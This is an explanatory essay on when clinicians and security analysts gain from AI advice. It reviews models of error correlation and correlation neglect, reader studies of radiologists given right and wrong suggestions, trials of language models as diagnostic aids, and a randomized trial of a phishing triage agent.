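The person who receives an alert usually has their own opinion. Suppose a doctor and a program each answer a yes-or-no question correctly in 80% of cases, and their errors are independent. In 100 cases, on average, both are right in 64, both are wrong in 4, and they disagree in 32. If the doctor settles the disagreements by tossing a coin, 16 of them are settled correctly and the total is 80, the same as either would get alone. If the doctor always picks the right side, the total is 96. The other 4 cases stay wrong because the doctor and the program agree on them, so the doctor has no sign of an error.

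All the gain therefore depends on knowing whether to trust the doctor's judgment or the program's advice, and this gets harder as the program improves. In the table below, the doctor's own accuracy stays at 80%.

| Program's accuracy | Disagreements per 100 cases | Highest possible accuracy | Share of disagreements the doctor must settle correctly to match the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 32 | 96% | 50% |
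| 90% | 26 | 98% | 69% |
| 95% | 23 | 99% | 83% |

With the 95% program, the doctor is right in only 4 of the 23 disagreements and has to find those 4 without overruling the program too often in the other 19. People are not very good at this. Participants in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) overrode an AI's advice in 30.5% of trials, and about two thirds of the advice they rejected was correct. More detailed displays made them follow the advice more often but didn't help them tell good advice from bad.

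Shared errors lower the highest accuracy a team can reach. If two judges who are each 80% accurate make half their errors on the same cases, they disagree in only 20 cases out of 100, and always picking the right judge in those cases gives 90% accuracy. Byun and Wilder compared human forecasts with those of OpenAI's GPT-5 models and found that the errors had a correlation of 0.96 on a general forecasting benchmark and 0.22 on the results of social science experiments. Telling the model to reason as a contrarian reduced these to 0.50 and −0.34, but most of the other prompts they tried made little difference. Even with the negative correlation, combining the forecasts reduced the squared error by only about 6% compared with the best use of the human forecasts alone. Forecasting may be an extreme case, because the same unexpected events mislead both people and models, whereas a tumour is already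 present in the image.

A person who knows how the program's errors relate to their own can benefit from any new information in its output. Byun and Wilder show that the conditions are much stricter for a person who is unsure how good the program is. To be certain of a gain, that person needs some minimum confidence that the program's output tracks the truth, and the program's errors must tend not to coincide with their own. If the errors do tend to coincide, the program must be informative enough, and the person's own judgment noisy enough, to compensate.

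Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) point out in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* that nobody can measure complementarity until the right answers are known, that two poor judges can achieve it and still perform poorly together, and that it doesn't account for the size or cost of the gain. It can also be a stricter goal than necessary, since a hospital might reasonably be content with a team that outperforms its doctors but not the software.

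### When combining opinions can't help

Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, ask when complementarity is possible at all. They divide cases into kinds, such as clear and blurred scans, and give the person and the algorithm an average error on each kind. They assume that the team's error on each kind falls somewhere between the two, depending on how much weight the person gives the algorithm. Complementarity is then impossible in any of these situations:

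- The person's error and the algorithm's error are each the same on every kind of case.
- One of them is at least as good as the other on every kind.
- The person gives the algorithm the same weight on every kind.

In their example, a doctor grades the severity of a disease from 0 to 5 and is off by 0.75 grades on average, while an algorithm is off by 0.5. The patients are split evenly between two kinds. The doctor's average error is 1 grade on the first kind and 0.5 on the second, while the algorithm's is 0.35 and 0.65. If the doctor mostly trusts the less accurate of the two, giving their own view 90% of the weight for the first kind and 10% for the second, the average error is 0.79, which is worse than either alone. With weights of 25% and 75%, the error is 0.53, which is better than the doctor's alone but slightly worse than the algorithm's.

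Donahue and colleagues then keep those better weights and the same overall averages but make the doctor and the algorithm differ more. The doctor's errors on the two kinds of patients are now 1.15 and 0.35, and the algorithm's are 0.2 and 0.8. The team's overall error falls to 0.45, lower than either has alone. But for patients of the second kind, the error rises from 0.35 with the doctor alone to 0.46 with the team. Complementarity requires some kind of case on which the doctor is better than the algorithm, and giving the algorithm any weight makes the results worse on those cases.

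These impossibility results depend heavily on the assumption that the team can't do better than both members on the same kind of case. If one estimate is a grade too high and the other a grade too low, giving each a fixed weight of one half produces exactly the right answer. Discussion can also lead to an answer that neither side initially proposed, as Ferrario and colleagues note. The results therefore apply better to a doctor who has to choose between two verdicts than to one who combines measurements or talks a case through.

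Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that a doctor can't safely avoid the problem by believing whichever side is more confident, even when both sides are well calibrated. A side is well calibrated if, for example, 70% of the cases to which it gives a 70% probability turn out positive. Suppose the software gives 100 patients a 95% chance of disease, and 95 of them have it. If the doctor disagrees about exactly the 5 healthy ones, the software is wrong every time they disagree, even though it is perfectly calibrated.

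The theorem covers every fixed rule that turns the two judges' probabilities into a yes or no. Unless the rule essentially always follows the same judge, it does worse than the less accurate judge in some situation. The one exception is complete certainty. A calibrated judge who gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1 is always right, so one judge can safely decide while the other corrects only mistakes it is certain about. The theorem rules out only a guarantee, so averaging or majority voting may still work well in most real situations. To know that it will, one needs either independent errors or data on what both judges concluded and what turned out to be true.

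### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose a patient has a 10% chance of having a tumour. A radiologist sees a shadow that is nine times as common in patients with a tumour as in those without. Software also flags the scan, and its flags are nine times as common in patients with a tumour too. The shadow raises the odds of a tumour from 1 to 9 to 1 to 1, or 50%. If the flag is independent evidence, it raises them to 9 to 1, or 90%. But if the software flagged the scan because of the same shadow, the probability stays at 50%. A radiologist who then becomes 90% sure has counted the shadow twice, a mistake known as correlation neglect.

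Amin and colleagues model the available evidence as a pool of small cues. The person has some of them and the AI system has some, and the overlap is the share of the AI system's cues that the person already has. The person knows how good each source is but treats the two as independent. The task is to estimate a quantity, and the loss is the expected squared error:

- Person alone: 1 / (P + H)
- AI alone: 1 / (P + A)
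- Person with AI: 1 / T + 2λA / T², where T = P + H + A

P is the precision of what everyone knows beforehand, H and A are the precisions of the person's and the AI system's evidence, and λ is the overlap between them. The λ term is the penalty for shared evidence. The next table applies these formulas with P = H = 1 and λ = 2/3. The ideal column shows the loss of someone who combines the evidence without double-counting.

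| AI precision | Person alone | Person with AI | AI alone | Ideal combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.500 | 0.510 | 0.769 | 0.491 |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.481 | 0.500 | 0.455 |
| 1.4 | 0.500 | 0.456 | 0.417 | 0.415 |

In the first row, the weak AI system makes the person worse, which Amin and colleagues call impairment. In the other two rows, the AI system makes the person better, which they call augmentation. The middle row also shows complementarity, because the person with AI beats both the person alone and the AI system alone. In the last row, the AI system alone does best, which they call automation.

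When the overlap is below one half, even a weak AI system helps. Above one half, it helps only if its precision exceeds (P + H)(2λ − 1), which is 0.67 in this example. With the same values, the complementarity regime disappears above an overlap of 0.75, and the better choice is always the person alone or the AI system alone. The ideal combination has the lowest loss in every row, so impairment and automation both result from the person's mistake.

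Under this model, an alert's usefulness may depend on where it comes from. Software that compares a login with weeks of history probably gives the analyst new information, while software that analyzes the same X-ray as the radiologist may not. Even then, the overlap between the software and the radiologist may be modest, since they can detect different things in the same image.

Amin and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion, that automation is eventually unavoidable if AI systems keep improving and people don't get better at using them. In their model, an AI system that picks up more cues at random from the same pool keeps roughly the same overlap, so as it improves, it moves down the table until it does better alone than with a person. This requires some initial overlap and a fixed pool. New kinds of data, such as earlier mammograms that the software could not previously use, could change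 the overlap.

*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) extends the model to yes-or-no decisions and adds trust, the factor by which a person discounts the AI system's evidence. Distrust partly protects people who double-count shared evidence. If they give the AI system's evidence half the proper weight, a weak system starts to harm their decisions at an overlap of 75% instead of 50%. But distrust makes people underuse good advice, so a strong AI system working alone starts to outperform the team sooner.

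The data used to test the model came from online workers who answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with an AI system's help. Their accuracy rose from 61% to 82%. Workers with GPT-4o, now an old system, reached 85%, but GPT-4o alone reached 88%. Workers with a weaker system, Llama-3.1-8b, did about as well as that system alone.

The workers gave the AI systems' advice only about a quarter of the weight it warranted, and the data ruled out complete correlation neglect. The estimated overlap was only 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama, so double-counting could not have done much harm. Under-reliance was the larger problem. But *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports that radiologists in an earlier experiment made both mistakes.

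### Whether people learn to use the machine better

The prediction that automation will do better assumes that people keep making the same mistake. Amin and colleagues leave learning to future work, but other experiments show that people can learn a lot when they find out quickly whether the machine was right.

Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, asked 200 people to judge, over 50 trials, whether an AI system's answer was correct. Participants could use only the system's stated confidence to decide, and they received feedback after every trial. Among those given an overconfident system, accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten trials to 87% in the last ten. Among those given a system whose high confidence meant that its answer was probably wrong, accuracy rose only from 42% to 69%, and 44% never really learned the pattern.

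Without feedback, people are much worse at telling reliable advice from unreliable advice. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants discuss reasoning questions with an AI assistant that was always right, always wrong or right half the time. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they came to trust the reliable assistant 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21% of the time. When they didn't see it, the assistant that was always wrong still persuaded them 48% of the time, and the one that was always right 38%. Each participant had only five conversations, so more experience might help, but only if people had some way to discover mistakes.

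People in hospitals and SOCs get more feedback about false alarms than about misses. A radiologist who reads 5,000 mammograms in a year with the program from the first example will see about 500 false alarms but only about 3 cancers that the program missed, and will learn of some of those only much later. The radiologist therefore learns to doubt the program's alerts much faster than they learn when to doubt a negative result. The problem is worse for security analysts, because many missed attacks are never discovered.

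Neither experiment tested whether people learn to recognise shared evidence. This is harder than learning how often a machine is right, because people must notice that the machine tends to be wrong in the same cases as they are. A hospital that records radiologists' unaided verdicts could check for shared errors by comparing those verdicts with the software's output and the eventual diagnosis over thousands of cases.

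## Experiments with clinicians given right and wrong advice

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) collected radiologists' judgments of chest X-rays made with and without software. Other researchers have given clinicians deliberately wrong advice and measured how much it swayed them. The results seem to conflict, since radiologists in the chest X-ray study gave the software too little weight, while clinicians in the other experiments made errors by following wrong advice.

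### Chest X-rays read with and without software

Agarwal and colleagues recruited 227 professional radiologists, most of them through companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals. The radiologists read X-rays of past patients of Stanford's hospital under four conditions: the X-ray alone, with the software's predictions, with the patient's history, and with both. For each possible finding, they set a slider to the probability that it was present and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

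The software was CheXpert, an academic neural network from 2019, trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. It displays a probability for each finding but doesn't use the patient's history (the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results). That history can change what an image means. A cloudy patch on the lung is probably pus if the patient has had a persistent cough, but without a cough it is more likely to be blood, which raises the probability of cancer.

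Most chest findings have no definitive test, so the right answers came from five experienced chest radiologists who had seen both the image and the patient's history. A finding counted as present if the average of the probabilities they gave was above 50%. "Accuracy" in this experiment therefore means agreement with these radiologists.

The main analysis covers two broad findings, cloudy patches in the lungs and abnormalities of the heart or the middle of the chest. The software alone was more accurate on these than 78% of the radiologists. An ideal combination of its predictions and a radiologist's judgment would have been more accurate than 86% of them. When radiologists saw the predictions, their probabilities moved about 18% closer to the software's, but their accuracy did not improve on average and they took 4% longer. The patient's history, by contrast, reduced their average error by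 4%.

The average effect was small because gains and losses roughly cancelled. Radiologists became more accurate when the software gave a finding a probability below 20%, and less accurate when its prediction was near the middle of the scale. The predictions also improved the accuracy of radiologists who had been unsure on their own and reduced that of radiologists who had been confident that nothing was there. Overall, 48% of the radiologists did better with the software.

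### How the researchers inferred two mistakes

Someone who combined the two sources correctly would do at least as well on average with a prediction as without it, since they could always ignore it. The losses in the middle of the scale therefore mean that radiologists must have made some mistake besides giving the software too little weight. A radiologist who only underweighted the prediction would still move in the right direction, just not far enough, so the prediction should help a little.

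Radiologists can adjust their estimates in the wrong direction if they ignore the overlap between the software's evidence and their own. Suppose 10% of patients have a cloudy patch, and the software gives a particular patient a 30% chance. Taken alone, that prediction is a reason for more concern. But it is a reason for less concern if the radiologist has already seen a shadow and thinks a patch is 50% likely, and the software usually gives 70% or more when a shadow like this is a real patch. A radiologist who treats the prediction as independent evidence would raise the estimate instead of lowering it. In the data, when the software gave a probability between 20% and 60%, radiologists raised their estimates on average, whereas correct reasoning would have lowered them.

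To measure both mistakes, Agarwal and colleagues used pairs of readings from 68 radiologists. Of these, 33 worked at a Vietnamese hospital group and read the same 60 patients under all four conditions, in sessions at least two weeks apart. The other 35 read 50 patients first without the software and then with it. The researchers fitted this rule, written here in odds:

final odds = (strength of the software's evidence)^b × (radiologist's own odds)^d

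Strength is a likelihood ratio, as in the previous section. Someone who weighs everything correctly has b = 1 and d = 1. The radiologist's own odds come from the reading without software, and the final odds come from the reading with it.

The strength of the software's evidence is harder to measure because it depends on what the radiologist already knows. Agarwal and colleagues calculated it in two main ways. In the first, they trained a statistical model to predict the panel's answer from both the software's prediction and the radiologist's unaided probabilities, which shows how much the prediction adds to the radiologist's own judgment. In the second, they ignored any overlap with the radiologist's view and measured only how far the prediction departs from the base rate. The radiologists' final probabilities fitted the second calculation much better.

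In that version, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88. Suppose a radiologist thinks a finding is 50% likely, and the software's evidence is nine times as likely if the finding is present than if it is absent. Giving that evidence full weight would raise the probability to 90%, but with b = 0.26 it rises only to 64%. The online workers in the previous section also gave AI advice about a quarter of the weight it warranted, but there was little overlap for them to neglect.

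In 22.5% of their assessments, radiologists moved in the wrong direction because they ignored the overlap, and the software made them less accurate. In another 25.1%, they ignored the overlap but still moved in the right direction without overshooting, and the software helped considerably. In the remaining half, they moved in the right direction but possibly too far, and they became slightly less accurate.

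The evidence for under-reliance and neglected overlap is less direct than the evidence that accuracy didn't improve. Agarwal and colleagues registered the experiment in advance but not this statistical model. They ruled out one plausible alternative explanation, that radiologists only revise their estimates upwards because they fear being sued for a miss. Radiologists lowered their estimates when the software was confident that a finding was absent. Poor training on the software also seems an unlikely cause, since participants saw 50 example X-rays with its output and had to pass a comprehension test. The figures for b and d are averages over radiologists who differed considerably, and a newer program with different errors could produce different figures.

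### Mammograms with wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each. Its first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists some reason to trust it. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the right category. The last column combines the other two over the 40 mammograms.

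| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong | All 40 mammograms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

Someone who copied every suggestion would have been right 70% of the time, and only the very experienced radiologists did that well. Experience made little difference when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, very experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as inexperienced ones to choose the correct category, but they still chose the wrong one more than half the time.

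Diagnostic Imaging, a trade publication, reports that the experiment had no readings without the system, so these figures don't show how much harm the wrong suggestions did. If the inexperienced radiologists would have scored 60% on their own, wrong suggestions lowered their score by 40 percentage points and right ones raised it by 20. If they would have scored 40%, wrong suggestions lowered it by 20 points and right ones raised it by 40.

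In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined scans of the brain's arteries from 20 cases, both with and without software that marked possible aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall). Some marks wrongly pointed to harmless variations in the arteries. On the scans with wrong marks, inexperienced readers judged the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the software and 7 of 30 with it. For moderately experienced readers the figure fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it was 19 both times. Nine readers are too few to show that wrong advice doesn't affect experts, and it did affect the very experienced radiologists in Dratsch's study.

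In a larger study with a similar finding on expertise, nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care physicians, used an AI system that assessed skin conditions and explained its reasoning. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that persuasive wrong answers had much less influence on people with more clinical training, but still had some.

### Whether the machine matters or only the wrong information

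Faulty advice from a language model misled physicians even though they had been trained to use AI and could choose whether to consult the model, according to Sánchez (2026) in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects diagnostic reasoning. The experiment, reported by Qazi and colleagues (2025) in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, compared physicians who received some faulty recommendations with physicians whose recommendations contained no errors.

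Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that this is the ordinary effect of wrong information. Their objection has force, because physicians who did equally well with right and wrong advice would have to be ignoring it, which would be a poor way to use a source that is usually right. A wrong laboratory result or a wrong remark from a senior colleague would presumably lower their scores too. Comparing faulty with error-free AI advice therefore can't show that people defer to machines in particular. To show that, an experiment would have to give the same wrong advice under both labels, "AI" and "colleague".

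Clinicians may make mistakes because the software gives them wrong information or because they stop looking for themselves when it is present. The harm to the patient is the same, but the remedy may differ. More accurate software is the best remedy if the only problem is wrong information, but if clinicians stop looking for themselves, a hospital also has reason to change how they use the software.

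Some evidence suggests that radiologists look less carefully when software misses a cancer. In an eye-tracking experiment described in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, radiologists' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the software missed the cancer. They also looked directly at these cases less often and for less time. Wrong information alone doesn't fully explain this, because a laboratory result doesn't usually affect how carefully a radiologist searches an image. It may still be reasonable to search less when a program that rarely misses cancers finds nothing.

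In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether physicians would abandon a wrong AI classification once their own experience contradicted it. In their first experiment, 105 physicians each treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly labelled half the patients highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half not very sensitive. For each patient, the physician saw the label, decided whether to give the drug, and then learned whether the patient had recovered. Whatever the label, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it.

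The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the patients labelled "sensitive" and 56% of those labelled "less sensitive". At the end they rated its effectiveness from 0 to 100. The correct rating was 50 for both groups, but their average ratings were 70 for the "sensitive" patients and 51 for the "less sensitive" ones. The typical physician left about 13 of the 30 "less sensitive" patients untreated. Treating them would have produced six or seven more recoveries.

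In the second experiment, with 118 physicians, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The physicians still gave it to 78% of the patients labelled sensitive and 37% of the others. They rated its effectiveness at 68 for the patients labelled sensitive and 47 for the others, when the correct answer for both was 0.

A physician who follows the labels collects lopsided evidence. In the second experiment, a typical physician left only six or seven "sensitive" patients untreated, too few to judge how such patients do without the drug. But across both labels, the same physician treated about 35 patients and left about 25 untreated, and the two groups recovered at the same rate. That should have raised serious doubts about the drug.

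These experiments don't show that the "AI" label caused the mistake. Vinas and colleagues had found the same pattern in an earlier study of ordinary internet users, in which they didn't attribute the classification to AI. In the first experiment with physicians, neither their attitudes to AI nor their views of the system's reliability predicted how often they gave the drug. Both results fit the view of Zwaan and colleagues that wrong information misleads people whatever its source. In the second experiment, physicians thought a useless drug substantially benefited even patients whom the system had labelled less sensitive, and the system's labels can't explain that mistake.

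The task was also far simpler than medical practice. The physicians had no patient history or examination to check the label against, and they didn't know whether anyone had validated the system. Doctors normally work within tested classifications and have good reason not to abandon one after a few surprising cases. Still, the experiments show that feedback alone may not correct a wrong classification when the classification also determines which patients receive treatment.

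### Language models as diagnostic aids

Researchers chose the errors in the experiments with wrong suggestions, but in trials of language models, physicians use a real system with whatever errors it makes.

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) compared physicians in family, internal or emergency medicine who could use GPT-4, now an old model, with others who had only conventional resources. Sánchez reports scores of 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Most of its advantage was lost when physicians used it, perhaps because they rejected good answers or didn't ask for them in a useful way.

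The ALLIANCE trial of August 2026 tested Prof. Valmed, a language model with European approval for medical use. Its 82 physicians came from seven institutions in Germany and Norway, and about a quarter were rheumatologists, according to MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026). Each physician diagnosed three difficult published cases: Cogan syndrome (a rare disease that affects the eyes and hearing), dermatomyositis, and familial Mediterranean fever. Half the physicians used Prof. Valmed. The control group could use any resource except a language model, according to the trial's registration on the website Syfrah.

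Both groups of physicians gave a diagnosis before and after using their tools. According to Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors' diagnostic accuracy* (2026), the share of correct first choices rose from 22.2% to 33.3% with Prof. Valmed, a language model, and from 23.3% to 35.0% with conventional search tools. The gains were similar, but physicians with Prof. Valmed took 94 seconds per case on average, less than half the control group's 206.

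Unlike GPT-4 in the earlier trial, Prof. Valmed did no better alone than the physicians who used it. Both put the correct diagnosis first in 33.3% of attempts. Prof. Valmed alone listed it among the top three in 47.6% of attempts. The physicians who used it did so in 49.2% and the control group in 39.2%, but the trial was too small to establish that the difference between the two groups was real. It also included only three cases, and a set of diseases that Prof. Valmed recognised more easily might have produced a clear gain.

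After using Prof. Valmed, the physicians' average confidence in their diagnoses rose from 39% to 57%, while their accuracy rose from 22% to 33%, so the gap widened from 17 to 24 percentage points. The control group was also overconfident. An exploratory analysis found a good deal of over-reliance on Prof. Valmed and little under-reliance, and only 36% of users said that mistakes were easy to fix, according to MedPage Today.

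Some of the same researchers had obtained a better result with medical students. In *Large Language Models Enhance Diagnostic Reasoning of Medical Students in Rheumatology*, Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues (2025) found that students with a language model were more accurate than both students with conventional resources and the model alone. The students with the model took 505 seconds per case, while the control group took 287. They may have gained because they spent longer questioning the model, but this is only a guess, since the two trials also had different participants.

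### How under-reliance and automation bias can both be true

Researchers use these terms for different things. Agarwal and colleagues measure how much weight radiologists give the software's advice, compared with the weight it deserves. Dratsch and colleagues count how often radiologists are right when a suggestion is wrong. A person can give advice too little weight in general and still follow it when it is wrong.

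Judging by their recommendations, the typical radiologist in the chest X-ray experiment treated a miss as about twice as bad as a false alarm. By the formula in the previous section, they should therefore recommend follow-up when they think a finding is more than 33% likely. A radiologist who puts the probability at 30% would not recommend it. Suppose the software then wrongly produces a strong prediction, one that is nine times as likely if the finding is present than if it is absent. With the estimated weights of 0.26 for the software's prediction and 0.88 for the radiologist's own estimate, the radiologist's probability rises to 46%. They now recommend a needless follow-up, even though they gave the prediction only about a quarter of its proper weight.

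Someone who weighed the evidence perfectly would have raised their estimate to 79% and made the same recommendation. Following a wrong output is therefore a mistake in reasoning only when the person had enough other evidence to reject it.

Under-reliance and automation bias also both appear within the mammography experiment. Very experienced radiologists chose the wrong category for about 18% of the mammograms with a right suggestion and 55% of those with a wrong one. Over the 40 mammograms, that is about 5 errors despite right advice and 6 or 7 with wrong advice. If only 2 of the 40 suggestions had been wrong and the radiologists had behaved the same way, they would have made about 7 errors despite right advice and 1 with wrong advice. Which problem does more harm depends largely on how often the software is wrong.

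The results of these experiments are hard to apply to a clinic. Dratsch and colleagues made 30% of the suggestions wrong so that they would have enough errors to study, but a hospital would probably not keep a program that failed so often. Radiologists may behave differently when errors are rare. They might trust the software more and check less, which would make each error more dangerous, or they might notice an odd suggestion more easily.

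Reader studies also have no patients, so a missed tumour harms nobody and leads to no lawsuit. A participant's verdict is final, whereas in Norwegian screening a second radiologist or a consensus meeting can catch one radiologist's mistake. In the chest X-ray experiment, participants were about as accurate as the Stanford radiologists who originally read the same scans, and paying some participants for accuracy made no significant difference, which suggests they were not careless. But a possible bonus of $120 is a weak substitute for responsibility for a patient, and only trials in working clinics can show whether the software changes what happens to patients. Sánchez concludes that the evidence of harm from reliance on AI comes from single studies or studies with limited designs and doesn't establish how large or lasting the harm is.

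### Results across many studies

The results of individual experiments depend heavily on the cases and software chosen, so it helps to look at many together. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, analysed data from 52 clinical studies. Medical AI could make clinicians more accurate, but clinicians and software together rarely achieved full complementarity. The benefit was larger when clinicians saw the case and the software's output together than when they judged the case first. A later section examines this design choice.

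Junior clinicians gained more than senior ones. This fits the mammography and aneurysm experiments, in which less experienced readers were easier to sway. People who follow advice more readily gain more when it is right and lose more when it is wrong, so juniors should benefit most from software that is much better than they are. In the chest X-ray experiment, however, neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted which radiologists the software helped. According to a later analysis that Agarwal and colleagues cite, the radiologists who gained most had a more realistic idea of their own accuracy.

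Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) pooled 106 experiments from many fields, including medicine. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to outperform both when people alone did better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. In the chest X-ray experiment, the software alone was more accurate than about three quarters of the radiologists, so most of them were in the second, less favourable situation.

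## Experiments with security analysts and baggage screeners

Few security experiments have deliberately given people wrong advice, as Dratsch and colleagues did with radiologists. One such experiment was about phishing emails, which trick people into giving away a password or opening harmful software. When an employee reports a suspicious email, an analyst decides whether it is an attack.

### Microsoft's phishing trial

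Bono (2025), who works for Microsoft, tested one of the company's products in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*. The product labels each reported email malicious or non-malicious and gives a short reason. A group of 167 professional analysts from outside Microsoft each judged 25 emails from a set of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported. Expert graders had found 11 of the 93 malicious. For each email, the analysts could open screenshots, the raw text, cleaned attachments and pictures of the pages behind the links. Their pay depended on speed and accuracy, with four points for recognising an attack and one for clearing a harmless email.

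Bono assigned the analysts to three groups at random. The control group (52 people) saw the emails in random order and heard nothing about AI. The blind group (59) first saw the emails that the agent had labelled malicious, but didn't know the emails were sorted. The aware group (56) saw the emails in the same order as the blind group, along with the agent's verdicts and reasons. Bono also told this group that about 80% of the agent's malicious verdicts and 95% of its non-malicious verdicts were correct.

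The agent made no mistakes on the 93 emails, although it detects only about 80% of attacks in Microsoft's larger internal samples. To see how analysts respond to errors, Bono planted two in each queue. One was a harmless email labelled malicious, and the other was an attack labelled non-malicious, with a reason that suited a harmless email of the same kind. For example, an attack impersonating Microsoft 365 came with the reason the agent had given for a genuine Microsoft 365 message.

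| Email | Agent's verdict | Judged wrongly by control group | Judged wrongly by aware group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | Malicious | 18% | 12% |
| Harmless | Non-malicious | 35% | 14% |
| Harmless | Malicious (planted error) | 48% | 54% |
| Attack | Non-malicious (planted error) | 17% | 46% |

The verdicts helped most with ordinary harmless emails, where they cut false alarms by more than half. They did the most harm with the planted attacks, where analysts who saw a non-malicious verdict missed 46%, compared with 17% for those who saw no verdict.

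The planted false alarms had no clear effect. The aware group accepted 54% of them, but the control group judged 48% of the same emails malicious without any prompting. Bono concludes that analysts do not accept malicious verdicts uncritically. In fieldwork at the university SOC, Banstola and colleagues likewise found that analysts closed seven tickets as benign after the assistant had drafted them as malicious. But each analyst in the trial saw only one planted false alarm. With about 50 answers in each group, the result is compatible with anything from a 13-percentage-point fall in wrong answers to a 25-point rise.

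Over the whole queue, these percentages imply that the control group judged about 68% of emails correctly and the aware group about 83%. The agent alone, even with its two planted errors, judged about 92% correctly. The analysts improved a good deal with the agent's help but still did worse than the agent alone, which matches the pattern that Vaccaro and colleagues found across many fields. Both groups and the agent caught about four in five attacks, so the differences in accuracy came from false alarms.

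Unexpectedly, analysts with less than a year in the job caught 8 to 9 percentage points more attacks than the others, whereas in the mammography experiment the least experienced readers did worst. According to Bono, the junior analysts probably did better because they sort reported emails every day and senior analysts don't.

### Where the 6.5-fold gain comes from

The paper's headline result is that analysts with the agent find 6.5 times as many attacks per minute. No analyst in the trial worked that way. The aware group took 50.5 minutes for the 25 emails and the control group 56.9, a difference that could be due to chance. (The paper labels its times per email as seconds, but they add up to these totals only if they are minutes.)

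The 6.5 comes from a calculation about how companies use the product. In ordinary use, the agent closes the emails it considers non-malicious, and analysts see only the rest. Bono simulated this by counting only the aware group's work on emails labelled malicious, using this measure:

attacks found per minute = share of reviewed emails that are attacks × share of those attacks the analyst recognises ÷ minutes per email

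Of the 93 emails, 11.8% were attacks, so an analyst without the agent opens eight or nine emails for each attack. If a perfect agent closed all the harmless ones, the analyst would open only attacks, which alone would multiply the rate by about 8.5. The estimated gain is smaller mainly because analysts spent longer on each malicious email.

Bono then applied the same calculation to the blind group, which never saw a verdict. Closing the benign emails, which analysts then no longer had to review, accounted for 83% of the gain. The verdicts and reasons given for the remaining emails accounted for the other 17%.

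The gain depends on the agent's accuracy and the share of emails that are attacks. If the agent catches 80% of attacks and is right 80% of the time when it calls an email malicious, the gain falls to 5.0. If, in addition, 20% of the emails are attacks, it falls to 3.1 because there are fewer harmless emails to remove.

The effect on missed attacks also depends on the agent's accuracy. With the perfect agent, sensitivity rose from 79% in the control group to 88%. With the 80% agent it was 70%, because the agent closes a fifth of the attacks and analysts miss 12% of the rest. After adjustment for the analysts' experience, the difference from the control group was 4 percentage points and not statistically significant. Bono concludes that the faster work doesn't reduce protection. But the trial was too small to establish that sensitivity would stay within a narrow band, such as 3 points either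 way, which was one of its questions.

The aware group spent 53% more time on each malicious email than the control group, which Bono interprets as analysts shifting their attention to the dangerous emails. But the difference may simply reflect the order of the emails. Most of the malicious ones came first in the aware group's queue, when people were still learning the task, while the control group saw them at random points. The blind group had the same order as the aware group, so comparing their times could have shown which explanation was right, but Bono compares times only between the aware and control groups.

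### Reviewing the emails the agent calls benign

Bono also concludes that analysts need not review the non-malicious verdicts, because they would probably agree with them. The trial's figures support this less than they may seem to. If 95% of these verdicts are right, 50 of every 1,000 are attacks wrongly cleared. Reviewers who miss 46% of those would still catch 27 attacks that would go undetected if the emails were closed without review.

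Reviewing 1,000 emails at 1.8 minutes each takes about 30 hours, or a little over an hour for each attack found. Reviewers would also wrongly flag 14% of the 950 harmless emails, which is 133 false alarms. Even ignoring the reviewers' time, the review is worthwhile only if missing an attack is at least about five times as bad as a false alarm. The trial's scoring made it four times as bad, so closing the emails without review scores slightly better. But missing an attack seems likely to be more than five times as bad for a company where one stolen password can let an intruder into the network.

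The 95% figure assumes that a fifth of reported emails are attacks. If the share were 11.8%, as in Microsoft's sample, an agent with the same 80% accuracy would leave about 27 attacks in every 1,000 closed emails, and reviewers would catch about 14 of them. The break-even ratio would rise to about nine. A company with few analysts might reasonably decide, given its staff and costs, to spend the 30 hours on other alerts, but the trial doesn't show that review is useless.

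All the miss rates come from only 11 malicious emails, and the planted misses from 10 of them. Another set of attacks could produce different figures, particularly if some were harder to recognise. The wrong reasons were also artificial, and Bono's team made sure that no detail in them obviously conflicted with the email. An agent's real mistakes might come with reasons that are easier to recognise as wrong, or with more convincing ones written for the particular email.

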